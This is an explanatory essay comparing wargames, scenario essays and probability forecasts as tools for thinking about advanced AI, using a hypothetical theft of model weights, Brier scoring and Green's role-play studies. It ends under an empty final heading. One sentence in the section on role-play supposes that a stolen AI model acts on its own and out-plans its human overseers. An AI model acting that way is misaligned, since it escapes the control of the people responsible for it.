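# Wargames compared with essays and forecasts as ways of thinking about advanced AI

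## What a wargame, a scenario essay and a forecast each produce

In a wargame, people in assigned roles make decisions that shape what happens next. A scenario essay describes one possible future as a sequence of events. A forecast is a probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates, for an event defined precisely enough that people can later check whether it happened. Researchers, officials and companies use all three to think about advanced AI, especially systems that could do most of the research that improves AI.

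A wargame produces a record of who decided what, and players who remember having to decide. A scenario essay produces a story in which each event causes the next. A forecast produces a number that anyone can score once the outcome is known. These are poor substitutes for one another, because a wargame doesn't estimate when an event will happen and a forecast of the date doesn't describe what a president would do that day.

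In a wargame, as US joint doctrine defines it, people "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". This requires neither soldiers nor computers. Appleget, Kline and Burks cite this definition and complain that too many people in the US Department of Defense take wargames for computer simulations of combat that produce quantitative analyses. Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College when he wrote *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, adds that an event was a discussion rather than a wargame if its only data is what the participants said. Insiders call such events BOGSATs, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table".

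*Trends in Modern War Gaming* credits William McCarty Little, a retired naval lieutenant, with developing two-sided gaming at the US Naval War College after he joined the faculty in 1887. In the mid-1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, applied the method to international politics. Its mathematicians and social scientists built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians failed because they could not turn human behaviour into usable entries for game-theory matrices, while universities and the State Department adopted the social scientists' model. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a 1961 game. Herman Kahn pioneered written scenarios at RAND in the 1960s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made them famous in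 business. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) credits scenario planning with helping Shell outperform its competitors after the 1973 oil shock.

### One turn of a tabletop exercise

Most AI wargames are tabletop exercises, which are played as facilitated discussions and usually last a few hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the format between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually don't change the scenario. A full-scale wargame can run for more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

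Suppose a sponsor wants to know how a government would react to the theft of a leading AI model. The thief would copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A wargame on this question might have four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, the American company that lost the weights, and a rival company.

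The turn opens with a briefing by the facilitator, who leads the game and tells the players what happens. The facilitator describes the starting situation, in which the weights left the company's servers two weeks ago and US intelligence suspects China but isn't sure. Each team also gets a private sheet. The company's team learns from its sheet that the company's managers ignored a warning.

The teams then withdraw and choose their actions in secret, each committing itself before it learns what the others have done. Intelligence Rising, the game about an AI race that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, works this way. Besides dividing up its research effort, each team may take only two policy actions per turn, a limit the designers set to make attention scarce. Under such a rule, the US team in the theft game cannot impose sanctions, take over the company's security, brief the allies and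 open a private channel to Beijing all at once. It might order the company to take the model offline and privately ask Beijing to delete the copy. The company, unaware of this, might announce that it will release its next model early, while the Chinese team denies everything and puts its researchers to work on the copy.

The facilitator then adjudicates, deciding what these actions cause in combination. The facilitator rules that Beijing hears of the early release before it has answered the private message, and takes the message for a stalling tactic. The company is now openly defying an order it had not seen when it made its choice. No team wanted this situation, and the next turn begins from it.

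In the debrief after the last turn, the players drop their roles and explain what they knew, wanted and feared. This is when the US team learns why its message failed. Much of a game's value to outsiders depends on somebody writing this down, which often doesn't happen. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming scholar at the Hoover Institution, notes that archived games generally include their moves and outcomes only if a stenographer sat with the control team.

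### Who decides what happens

How umpires adjudicate a wargame determines how much an analyst can infer from its outcome. Rubel separates games that umpires assess rigidly from games that they assess freely. Under rigid assessment, rules and results tables settle every move, wherever that takes the game. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to look for its causes. Under free assessment, the umpires use their judgement and may steer the game. If the sponsor needs a certain situation by the afternoon, they work out what must have happened to produce it. Rubel thinks such games are good for finding flaws in plans but useless for finding out "who would win".

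Many designs mix the two. Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* describes a matrix game as one in which a player may propose any plausible action, and structured argument among the players largely determines its chances of success.

Dice add luck that the facilitator cannot control, but an unlikely roll can decide the game. Rubel tells of a board game at the Naval War College in which a weak fleet scored a hit only on a one or a two from a ten-sided die. It scored five hits in a row, a chance of about three in ten thousand, and crippled a much stronger opponent. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" the losing student exclaimed. If the game were played a thousand times, an analyst would set this result aside as a fluke, but most wargames are played only once.

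No results table exists for the theft of an AI model, because there is no body of past cases to build one from. The facilitator therefore has to decide the outcome using their own beliefs about AI and governments.

### Four purposes of a policy game

In 2020 Elizabeth (Ellie) Bartels, a game designer who worked at RAND, sorted policy games into four types by what the sponsor hopes to learn, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them. One type, the system exploration game, draws out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. For the theft question, an intelligence officer, a sanctions lawyer and a company's head of security might play together so that the sponsor can see which parts of government the players expect to act at all.

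An alternative conditions game compares decisions under different circumstances. The sponsor could run the theft once with the culprit known and once with the culprit in doubt. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game designed for this kind of work. It had a system for recording play, and researchers could change key variables and run the game again.

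An innovation game is used to find options that break with the status quo, such as a response to theft other than sanctions or silence. An evaluation game is used to judge the players against a standard, such as whether the government team warned its allies within the day, as the plan requires. A team that abandons the plan fails an evaluation game, but in an innovation game it may have produced the kind of option the sponsor wanted.

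Teaching games don't fit this scheme as neatly, because they are meant to change the players, and any findings are a by-product. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, though they also use it to explore possible futures.

### The same theft as an essay

An essayist given the same question might write a scenario in which an engineer notices unusual traffic in March and the president hears of it four days later. The attorney general doubts that the government can legally order a private company to switch off a product. By summer, soldiers guard the data centres and the best researchers have begun to resign. Each event helps explain the next, so a reader can check every step and identify any that doesn't follow. This is hard to do with a game if the players didn't explain their reasoning. An essay can also cover ten years in an hour's reading, and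 it reaches people who would never set aside a day to play a game.

Stories of this sort can influence governments. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, retell how Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about a biological attack, alarmed President Clinton more than his official sources had. In 1998 he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The White House had also held a wargame on biological terrorism that March, so the request can't be attributed to the novel alone.

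A scenario essay has no one to object to the author's choices. The author decides what the president, the company and the thief do, so the thief does only what the author has thought of. Scenario planners reduce this problem by writing several futures, each plausible and none necessarily likely, but one person or team still makes every move.

### The same theft as a forecast

A forecaster has to narrow the question until its answer can be checked. For example, if a US company confirms before the end of 2027 that someone has stolen the weights of its leading model, will the US government impose sanctions over the theft within 90 days? The answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another has happened. If no company confirms a theft, the question lapses and nobody receives a score.

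The usual score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form for a yes-or-no question it is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gave sanctions a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they are imposed and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they are not. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question. A forecaster who said 95 percent scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it does not.

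Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. Someone who believes 70 percent and reports it can expect 0.21, while exaggerating to 95 percent raises the expected score to about 0.27. A single result proves little about a forecaster's skill, since events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. Distinguishing skill from luck requires an average over many questions, but the largest events in AI may each happen only once.

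The formula can't score an essay, because an essay attaches no probability to its story. Marking the story right or wrong would also be unfair. If it has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the one before, it has about an 11 percent chance of coming true in full, so a careful essay will probably get details wrong, just as a careless one will. Writers can put probabilities on particular claims, as the AI Futures Project did for the dates behind its 2025 essay *AI 2027*. The formula can then score those forecasts, but the score doesn't measure whether the rest of the story taught its readers anything.

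In a wargame, the designers decide that the theft happens, so the game is evidence only of how the players respond. Counting outcomes over many games does not give their real-world probabilities either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024 preprint) lists the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in 43 games. But the same few facilitators ran the games, and the rules gave every team a stock of "cyber power" to spend, so the results don't show that a real theft is 90 percent likely. The paper also reports that government policy in the games was slow and more often reactive than proactive, which is useful to anyone drafting a response plan.

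Rubel warns against this kind of counting. He imagines two naval games in which the same type of ship keeps sinking, which suggests the ship is weak. But in one of the games, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the staff handled the reports. The Hoover Institution is more hopeful and wants researchers to look for patterns of behaviour across games. Rubel's objection applies only partly to repeated runs of a single design, such as the 43, because their purposes and rules are at least similar, but the frequencies they produce still describe the game rather than real events.

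Researchers can check a game against reality by having people act out a real dispute without knowing its outcome, then comparing the players' decisions with the real ones. When Kesten Green did this, his role-players matched the real decisions more often than experts who tried to predict them.

### Timeline and takeoff

Forecasts about AI often conflate timelines and takeoff. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given capability. One milestone used in timelines is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Takeoff is the course and speed of progress once AI does much of the research that improves AI.

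Two people can agree on the timeline but disagree about takeoff. Both may expect the automated coder in 2029, while one expects AI far beyond human ability within a year of that and the other within fifteen years. A slip, which moves a forecast date later, changes the timeline but may not change the view of takeoff.

In the theft question, the timeline determines how long a government has to prepare, while the speed of takeoff determines how much its choices matter after the theft. If progress is slow, the stolen model is a year-old product by the time sanctions take effect. If progress is fast and the stolen model can do AI research, a government that takes 90 days to respond may act too late to affect the outcome.

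A forecast is best suited to the timeline, which it can give as a date that can prove right or wrong. An essay that dates its events makes claims about both the timeline and takeoff. A game usually fixes the timeline in its start state, and the playing time goes to what people do during takeoff.

### The case for playing it out

The best-known argument for games comes from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. In a 1987 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he argues that games can reach results ordinary analysis cannot, because a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent with other aims will make some of the moves the player did not think of, and the player then has to answer them. Schelling grants that games also motivate people and let officials try out policies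 they would not yet want to propose seriously, but he observes that neither benefit shows that games can reach results ordinary analysis cannot.

*Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) describes a case from RAND in which a team drafted a game-theoretic model of how a conflict in space might escalate, then had experts play a short manual version before paying to program it. The players escalated to "appear strong", as the model predicted, but they also took actions solely to signal their intentions. The designers had left such actions out of the model and saw at once that they belonged in it. Similarly, the US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) reports that players often find they must make a decision nobody had anticipated before the game can continue.

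Schelling's argument has a limit, since a whole room can share a blind spot. Perla and McGrady call one version of this the "sanitary fantasy", the assumption that nothing will go wrong and nobody will misbehave. They doubt that any designer of a game about the Iraq war would have included American troops' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, though it changed how the Arab world saw the United States. They write that even expert teams playing the enemy are "slaves to their own worldviews". A theft game played only by AI policy researchers would have the same weakness. A move that surprises people is also not necessarily likely, and Bartels treats it as a hypothesis to check against an adversary's doctrine and past behaviour, a computer model or a wider panel of experts.

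Perla and McGrady, who both designed games at the Center for Naval Analyses, focus instead on how playing affects the player. They call games "story-living" experiences, in which the designers present part of the narrative and the players construct the rest by choosing, speaking and defending their choices in front of others. Unlike a reader, a player must act and then face the results for the rest of the game. They argue that this "synthetic experience" stays with people and prepares them for the strain of real decisions in a way that reading does not.

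Perla and McGrady have little scientific support for this claim. In the experiment they cite, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who had read a plain one. They admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the experiment tested only readers, so it can't show how players differ from them. Part of their theory also fits awkwardly with the claim. They hold that the need to act triggers the mind's slower checking of fact against fiction, which would suggest that players doubt more than readers do. Their practical examples are mixed. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but a federal disaster game in July 2004 did not seem to help when Hurricane Katrina struck. Playing plausibly leaves a stronger impression than reading, but the accuracy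 of that impression depends on the facts built into the game, and some well-known military games have taught their players things that were false.

Rubel asks what kind of knowledge a wargame produces. He uses a scale from John Hanley, another student of wargaming, that ranks problems by how much about them is unknown. It starts with engineering problems, where every element is known, followed by problems where chance follows known statistics, and then problems where the outcome depends on opponents' free choices. The scale ends with what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, where people understand too little of the problem to state it in any of the other forms. War belongs in this last group, and it is reasonable to put a government's first response to the theft of a powerful AI there too. Such problems need a loosely structured tool, which produces loosely structured knowledge. Rubel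 calls this knowledge "indicative", meaning that a game at its best indicates what could happen and which causes might lead to which effects.

His example is the interwar Navy again. The games at Newport repeatedly indicated that a fleet sent to relieve the Philippines would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands on the way, which exposed how supply depended on distance. Even so, the Navy took years to give up its plan for a direct thrust from Pearl Harbor. The games could not predict when a war would start or who would win it.

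Some of a game's findings hold whether or not its scenario is realistic. In one homeland security exercise, officials of a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive in a disaster unless they formally asked for it. A theft game might similarly reveal that no agency present believes it has the power to take a company's model offline, and a lawyer could check afterward whether any of them does.

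People who run games therefore attach a standard warning to them. The Hoover Institution writes that "Wargames do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis," though they can help explain why and how an outcome came about. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), Bartels tells sponsors that a wargame is not the best approach if the answer they want is a number. The warning is sound, but Rubel points out that knowledge is useful for a decision only if it is accurate about what the decision will bring about, and to that extent it has to be predictive. An official who rewrites the response plan after a theft game is assuming that causes work the same way outside the room as they did inside it, and a Brier score can't test that assumption.

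## Role-play tested against expert prediction

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared role-play with prediction on six real conflicts. The paper opens with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its rivals would behave in a new wholesale market. Its executives role-played the rivals' managers, but ignored the result because it conflicted so strongly with their beliefs about the market. One of them later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". The story is weak evidence for role-play, because companies seldom tell researchers about role-plays that failed to predict what happened.

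### How the experiments worked

Green prepared a short description of each conflict, usually with the names changed, and a list of three to six decisions the parties might have reached. Three groups worked from this material. The first group, who had no special knowledge of the disputes, read the description and ticked the decision they thought most likely. Green calls this method unaided judgement.

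The second group were game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices that depend on what other people choose. Green emailed 558 addresses and got usable predictions from 21 people. They worked unpaid, spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, and knew he would publish their names.

The third group, mostly students, played the parties. Each player read one role before seeing the description, then met the others and improvised until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision served as the forecast, and nobody asked the players what the real parties had done. Players who ran out of time wrote down what they thought they would have decided.

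Across the six conflicts, the role-plays matched the real decision an average of 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the unaided judges 28 percent. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27 percent of the time.

### A steel company's investment

Green took one of the six, which he called Zenith Investment, from a television documentary about British Steel. A committee of managers with conflicting interests had to decide whether to invest in expensive new technology and, if so, whether to buy one plant or two.

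For this conflict, 170 students played in 17 groups of ten. The chairman of each group called a meeting, and Green encouraged members to talk privately beforehand, as real managers would. Some groups had little more than half an hour, and several players complained about the short time.

British Steel bought two plants, and so did ten of the 17 role-play groups. Only four of the 18 game theorists who tried this conflict got it right, and more than half predicted the company would buy none. The unaided judges were right six times out of 21, slightly worse than chance.

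Casting made little difference. In one session Green gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders, and the finance and planning roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of the eight groups he cast this way chose two plants, compared with five of the nine he cast at random.

### Eight conflicts and a ninth

Two commentaries on the 2002 study suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had tried to forecast. These were an employee's grievance over her pay grade, the phone company Alltel's hostile bid for its smaller rival CenturyTel, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates.

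The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. The first eight rows are from the 2005 study, and the Panalba row is from the 2002 study.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
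| Personal Grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average of these eight | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Panalba | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |

Across the eight conflicts, 23 game theorists made 101 forecasts and did no better than students using unaided judgement. The 105 role-plays were right twice as often. Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators how accurate they expected the methods to be. The median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play by novices, the reverse of the actual ranking.

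Role-play did even better when Green used the most common decision across the plays of each conflict as the forecast. This forecast was right for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was right for three.

Role-play failed to predict the outcome of Artists' Protest, in which Dutch artists occupied a major museum to demand financial support and the government gave in. Only four of 14 groups reached that outcome. Most of the others settled on a smaller concession, so a forecast based on them would have predicted that the government would give ground, but not that much. Running more groups would not have helped, because extra groups make a combined forecast more reliable only if the most common decision is the right one.

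In the Panalba case, the game theorists predicted the company's decision slightly more often than the role-players reproduced it. The US Food and Drug Administration had recommended that the drug company Upjohn take Panalba off the market, and the role-players acted as Upjohn's board. Of 83 boards, 76 percent chose to keep selling the drug and fight the ban, as Upjohn did, and none withdrew it. When 71 people answered as themselves, only 2 percent chose to fight, so the role changed what people were willing to do.

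The main comparison leaves out Panalba because no participant played the regulator. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that role-play suits conflicts in which the parties meet, and suggested calling such role-plays "simulated interactions", a term Green then adopted. The distinction is reasonable, but it removes the only conflict in which role-play did worse than the game theorists. With Panalba included, average accuracy is 63 percent for role-play and 37 percent for game theorists.

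### Armstrong's earlier tests

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had been running such tests since the 1970s, and Green took four of his first six conflicts from them. *Role Playing* (Armstrong 2001) reports that 56 percent of 143 role-play forecasts over five conflicts were right, compared with 16 percent of 172 forecasts from "expert opinion". The term "expert" overstates their expertise, since typically the same people served as "experts" on one conflict and as players in another.

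In one of the five, the appliance maker Philco proposed to sell its goods through a supermarket chain. The chain accepted. It also accepted in 75 percent of the role-plays, but only 3 percent of the predictors expected it to. Armstrong took part in another, a negotiation between the editors of an academic journal and its publisher. He was confident of a deal, but the talks failed. They also failed in 42 percent of the role-plays, though only 12 percent of the predictors had expected failure.

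The American football test was the best of the five because Armstrong ran it before anyone knew the outcome. In 1982 the players' union was demanding 55 percent of the clubs' gross revenue. Role-plays ended in a strike 60 percent of the time, and Armstrong published his prediction of a strike in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* on July 8, well before the players walked out.

In this case, the 55% Pay Plan in the table, the figures for role-players and game theorists may not measure the same thing. Armstrong describes the 60 percent as the share of role-plays that led to a strike. Green counts game theorists as right only if they predicted a long strike, which 29 percent did, although 88 percent predicted a strike of some length. If Armstrong's figure includes shorter strikes, the game theorists did better on this conflict than the role-players.

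### Thinking about the roles without playing them

Role-players know more about the parties than someone who reads only a summary, and they have a reason to see the dispute from one side. Perhaps a careful reader could get the same benefit alone, without role-play.

In an early test, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions from the supermarket and museum conflicts and asked them to discuss the situation from the parties' point of view before predicting the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles.

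Green and Armstrong returned to the question in 2011. *Role Thinking* used nine conflicts to test the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Participants thought about how each party would see the situation and then predicted the decision. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, who counted as the experts, were right in 31 percent of 101 forecasts. A larger group of second-year organisational behaviour students were right in 33 percent of 107. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time, and groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

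This is the best evidence that interaction itself improves predictions. Discussion alone can't explain the gap, since Armstrong's pairs also talked the problem over, but as observers with nothing to win from each other. In the role-plays, people made offers to someone who wanted something else, and when that person refused, they had to take the refusal into account in their next offer. Someone thinking alone has to guess each of those replies, and an early wrong guess throws off the later ones.

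Other commentators on the 2002 study offered their own explanations. According to a student's summary, *behavioral decision making forecasting* (2014), Shefrin argued that role-players share the biases of real decision-makers, which standard game theory leaves out. His example is an auction for a dollar in which the losing bidder also pays. At Harvard Business School the bidding passed a dollar, because each bidder preferred a slightly larger bid to a certain loss, and the organisers stopped it at $3.10. Wright's explanation, summarised in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), is that people have useful experience of conflict but see its relevance only once they are involved in one. These experiments did not directly test either explanation.

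### Prediction from similar cases

Forecasters can improve without role-playing if they use past cases systematically. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to list similar conflicts, rate each for similarity from 0 to 10, and say which of the given options its outcome resembled. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert had a different view.

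For Alltel's bid for CenturyTel, one expert listed a bank takeover rated 8, a merger of government agencies rated 4 and a merger of facilities rated 3. The rule picked the bank takeover, which implied that Alltel would get all of CenturyTel at about the price it had offered. Alltel got only the mobile phone business, the outcome that the expert's lowest-rated case implied.

The method did better elsewhere, and was right 46 percent of the time over the eight conflicts, against 32 percent for experts using unaided judgement. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), gives 45 percent for experts who worked alone. Accuracy rose to 60 percent when an expert could name at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, though this figure comes from only 23 forecasts. At that level the method is about as accurate as role-play and needs nobody to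 play the parts, but it depends on finding an expert with direct experience of a similar case.

### How much eight conflicts can prove

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any one conflict, and the probability of role-play winning all eight would be

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.004

which is the figure Green reports. The calculation properly treats each conflict as one piece of evidence. In 2002 Green had also used a test that treated every forecast as a separate piece, which overstates the case. All 17 Zenith groups read the same description, and if its wording favoured buying two plants, it favoured this in every group. A hundred more groups would give a better estimate of what people do with that description, but would say nothing about a ninth conflict.

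The choice of conflicts is a more serious worry. Armstrong concedes that researchers may pick past events because they are interesting, often because they surprised the experts. He and Green both found role-play's advantage about as large in the easier cases as in the hardest. But the table shows that unaided judges did much worse than chance on three conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work (Artists' Protest, the 55% Pay Plan and Distribution Channel), as one would expect if the outcomes were surprising. In the five conflicts that Green added, unaided judgement averages 43 percent and role-play 66 percent. Role-play still leads clearly, but by 23 points instead of 31.

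It is also unclear how far the experiments tested game theory. Six of the specialists who declined to take part told Green that the theory was the wrong tool for these problems. The economist Herbert Gintis told him that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Five students who had taken game theory courses rated how much the participants' explanations showed signs of using it, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green accepts that there is no evidence the participants built formal models. The experiments were therefore a fair test of asking game theorists for an opinion by email, which took them well under an hour, but a poor test of the theory.

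In his commentary, Armstrong argues instead that the design favoured the game theorists, because they had volunteered and cared about the result, while many role-players were students in a class. He was not a neutral judge, since he had collected much of the data and had told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied to the other commentators that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion, and he invited advocates of game theory to repeat the work. The 2005 and 2011 studies are not independent replications, because Green and Armstrong ran them.

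The list of options also limits the findings. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over, when they already knew the actual decision and had to include it. The players also saw the list and knew they would have to match their decision to one of its entries. These experiments therefore could not test Schelling's argument about moves a player would never have listed, because a move outside the list could not count as correct.

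### From pay disputes to advanced AI

The results apply most directly to the parts of an AI wargame in which a few parties who want different things have to reach a decision. In the theft game, this might be the meeting at which the White House and the company argue over taking the model offline. Green's evidence suggests that having people act out the meeting would predict its outcome better than asking an expert. Panalba is relevant too, because an AI company could easily have to decide whether to withdraw a profitable product that a regulator thinks is dangerous. What people say they would do as private citizens may be a poor guide to what they would do as board members.

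A sponsor would also have to run the meeting more than once. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, split between two separately written descriptions, so that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one. Most AI games run a given situation once, and a single role-play in these studies was wrong 38 percent of the time, even though the parties were known and the right answer was on the list. Language models could play the parties hundreds of times at little cost, but repeated plays from one description would still cover only one conflict.

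Armstrong also proposes treating the share of role-play sessions that end in a given outcome as the probability of that outcome, so four strikes in five sessions would mean an 80 percent chance of a strike. The experiments don't justify this. To test it, researchers would need many conflicts in which about 80 percent of the sessions ended the same way, and then count how often the real conflicts did too.

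Most AI games also continue well past a single meeting. In Green's role-plays the group's decision was the outcome, but an AI game continues from the facilitator's rulings, sometimes through several years of imagined time. Green's figures measure the accuracy of the players' decisions, not the facilitator's rulings. They also don't show whether role-play can predict timelines, because the players began with a dispute already under way.

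Role-play's advantage may also depend on how many sides are involved. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University staged mock conventions to predict whom the party out of office would nominate for president, with players representing states, interest groups and politicians. In the 12 contests from 1936 to 1984 that also had opinion polls, the mock conventions and the polls each picked eight nominees correctly. Armstrong concludes that role-play had no advantage in a contest with so many sides. An AI race involving several companies, two or more governments and their allies may be more like a convention than a pay dispute.

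None of the conflicts had a party more capable than the people playing it. A student can play an angry nurse or a steel executive defending a budget because the student knows what it is like to want more money or lose an argument in a meeting. If the stolen model in the theft game starts acting on its own and can out-plan everyone in the room, the person playing it can still choose only moves a person would think of.

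## How scenarios and games create false confidence

Green measured how often role-players reached the same decision as the real parties, not how sure people become of an outcome after they read a scenario or play through a crisis. That certainty can grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The best evidence for this comes from written scenarios, which are easier to test than games.

### Why a longer story can seem likelier

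In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published an experiment conducted in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations.

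An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because any future with both events includes a suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent for the two events together and 0.14 percent for the suspension. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

The two events have a joint probability of

P(invasion and suspension) = P(invasion) × P(suspension, given invasion)

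Tversky and Kahneman propose that people find it more natural to think about the chance of an effect once its cause has happened than about the chance that both happen. If a Soviet invasion of Poland had a 2 percent chance and would lead the US and the Soviet Union to suspend diplomatic relations half the time, the chance of both would be 1 percent. But a forecaster who has just pictured Soviet tanks in Warsaw is thinking about the 50 percent, which raises their estimate of the chance of both.

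Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the detail about age described an unrelated Mr. G., which removed the link between age and illness, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

Some of these errors could be misunderstandings. A student who sees both options might take "has had a heart attack" to mean that the man is 55 or younger. Such a misreading can't easily explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when they asked people to choose a bet, without mentioning probability. They described a die with four green and two red faces and asked 59 people which sequence of rolls they would rather bet on, red-green-red-red-red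 or the same five rolls followed by a green. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, but 63 percent preferred to bet on the longer one.

The Istanbul experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The story may have made the forecasters who saw it too confident, or the others may have underestimated the chance of a suspension because they couldn't think of a cause. Neither event happened, but the estimates were so low that this doesn't settle the question. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

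In *Burdensome Details*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the experiment to futurists, whose detailed accounts of the future can persuade people for the same reason. He doubts that knowing about the fallacy is enough protection. People can correct themselves when they see the long and short versions side by side, but a reader of a scenario essay sees only the long one.

### What each added step costs

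If each step in a ten-step essay is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The chance that the first three all come true is already down to 51 percent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time and finds each convincing may never notice how unlikely the whole essay is.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
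| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

The table also shows how a critic can make almost any story look improbable by splitting it into ten steps and rating each one slightly too low. If the right figure for each step is 95 percent and the critic uses 80, a story with about a 60 percent chance of coming true appears to have about an 11 percent chance.

An ending can also be more probable than the story that leads to it. In the essay on the theft of an AI model, soldiers end up guarding the data centres after an engineer notices odd traffic in March. They might also be sent there because of a bombing, or because a new president wants them there. The probability of the ending is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, including those nobody has written down. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios are a poor way to estimate this sum. A plan succeeds through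 one sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

### Too many possible futures

Scenario planners usually say that they write several futures so that no single story dominates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this remedy in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts work through different possible futures for a country such as Canada, then give each one a probability. The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every case, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals rose above 1 as the experts spelled out more possibilities. They rose more among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and otherwise forecast better, than among those who explain events with one big idea.

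Each story gains plausibility as the expert works on it, and the expert doesn't take an equal amount away from the others. Suppose a forecaster has imagined four American responses to the theft and gives 40 percent to sanctions, 30 percent to secret retaliation, 30 percent to negotiation and 25 percent to doing nothing. If exactly one of these will happen, the total of 125 percent is impossible. Subtracting 6.25 points from each brings it down to 100. With squared errors added up over the four responses, this improves the forecaster's score by

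4 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.016

whichever response the government chooses. The gain is small but certain. The correction doesn't help, however, if the government does a fifth thing.

### A trial of scenario training

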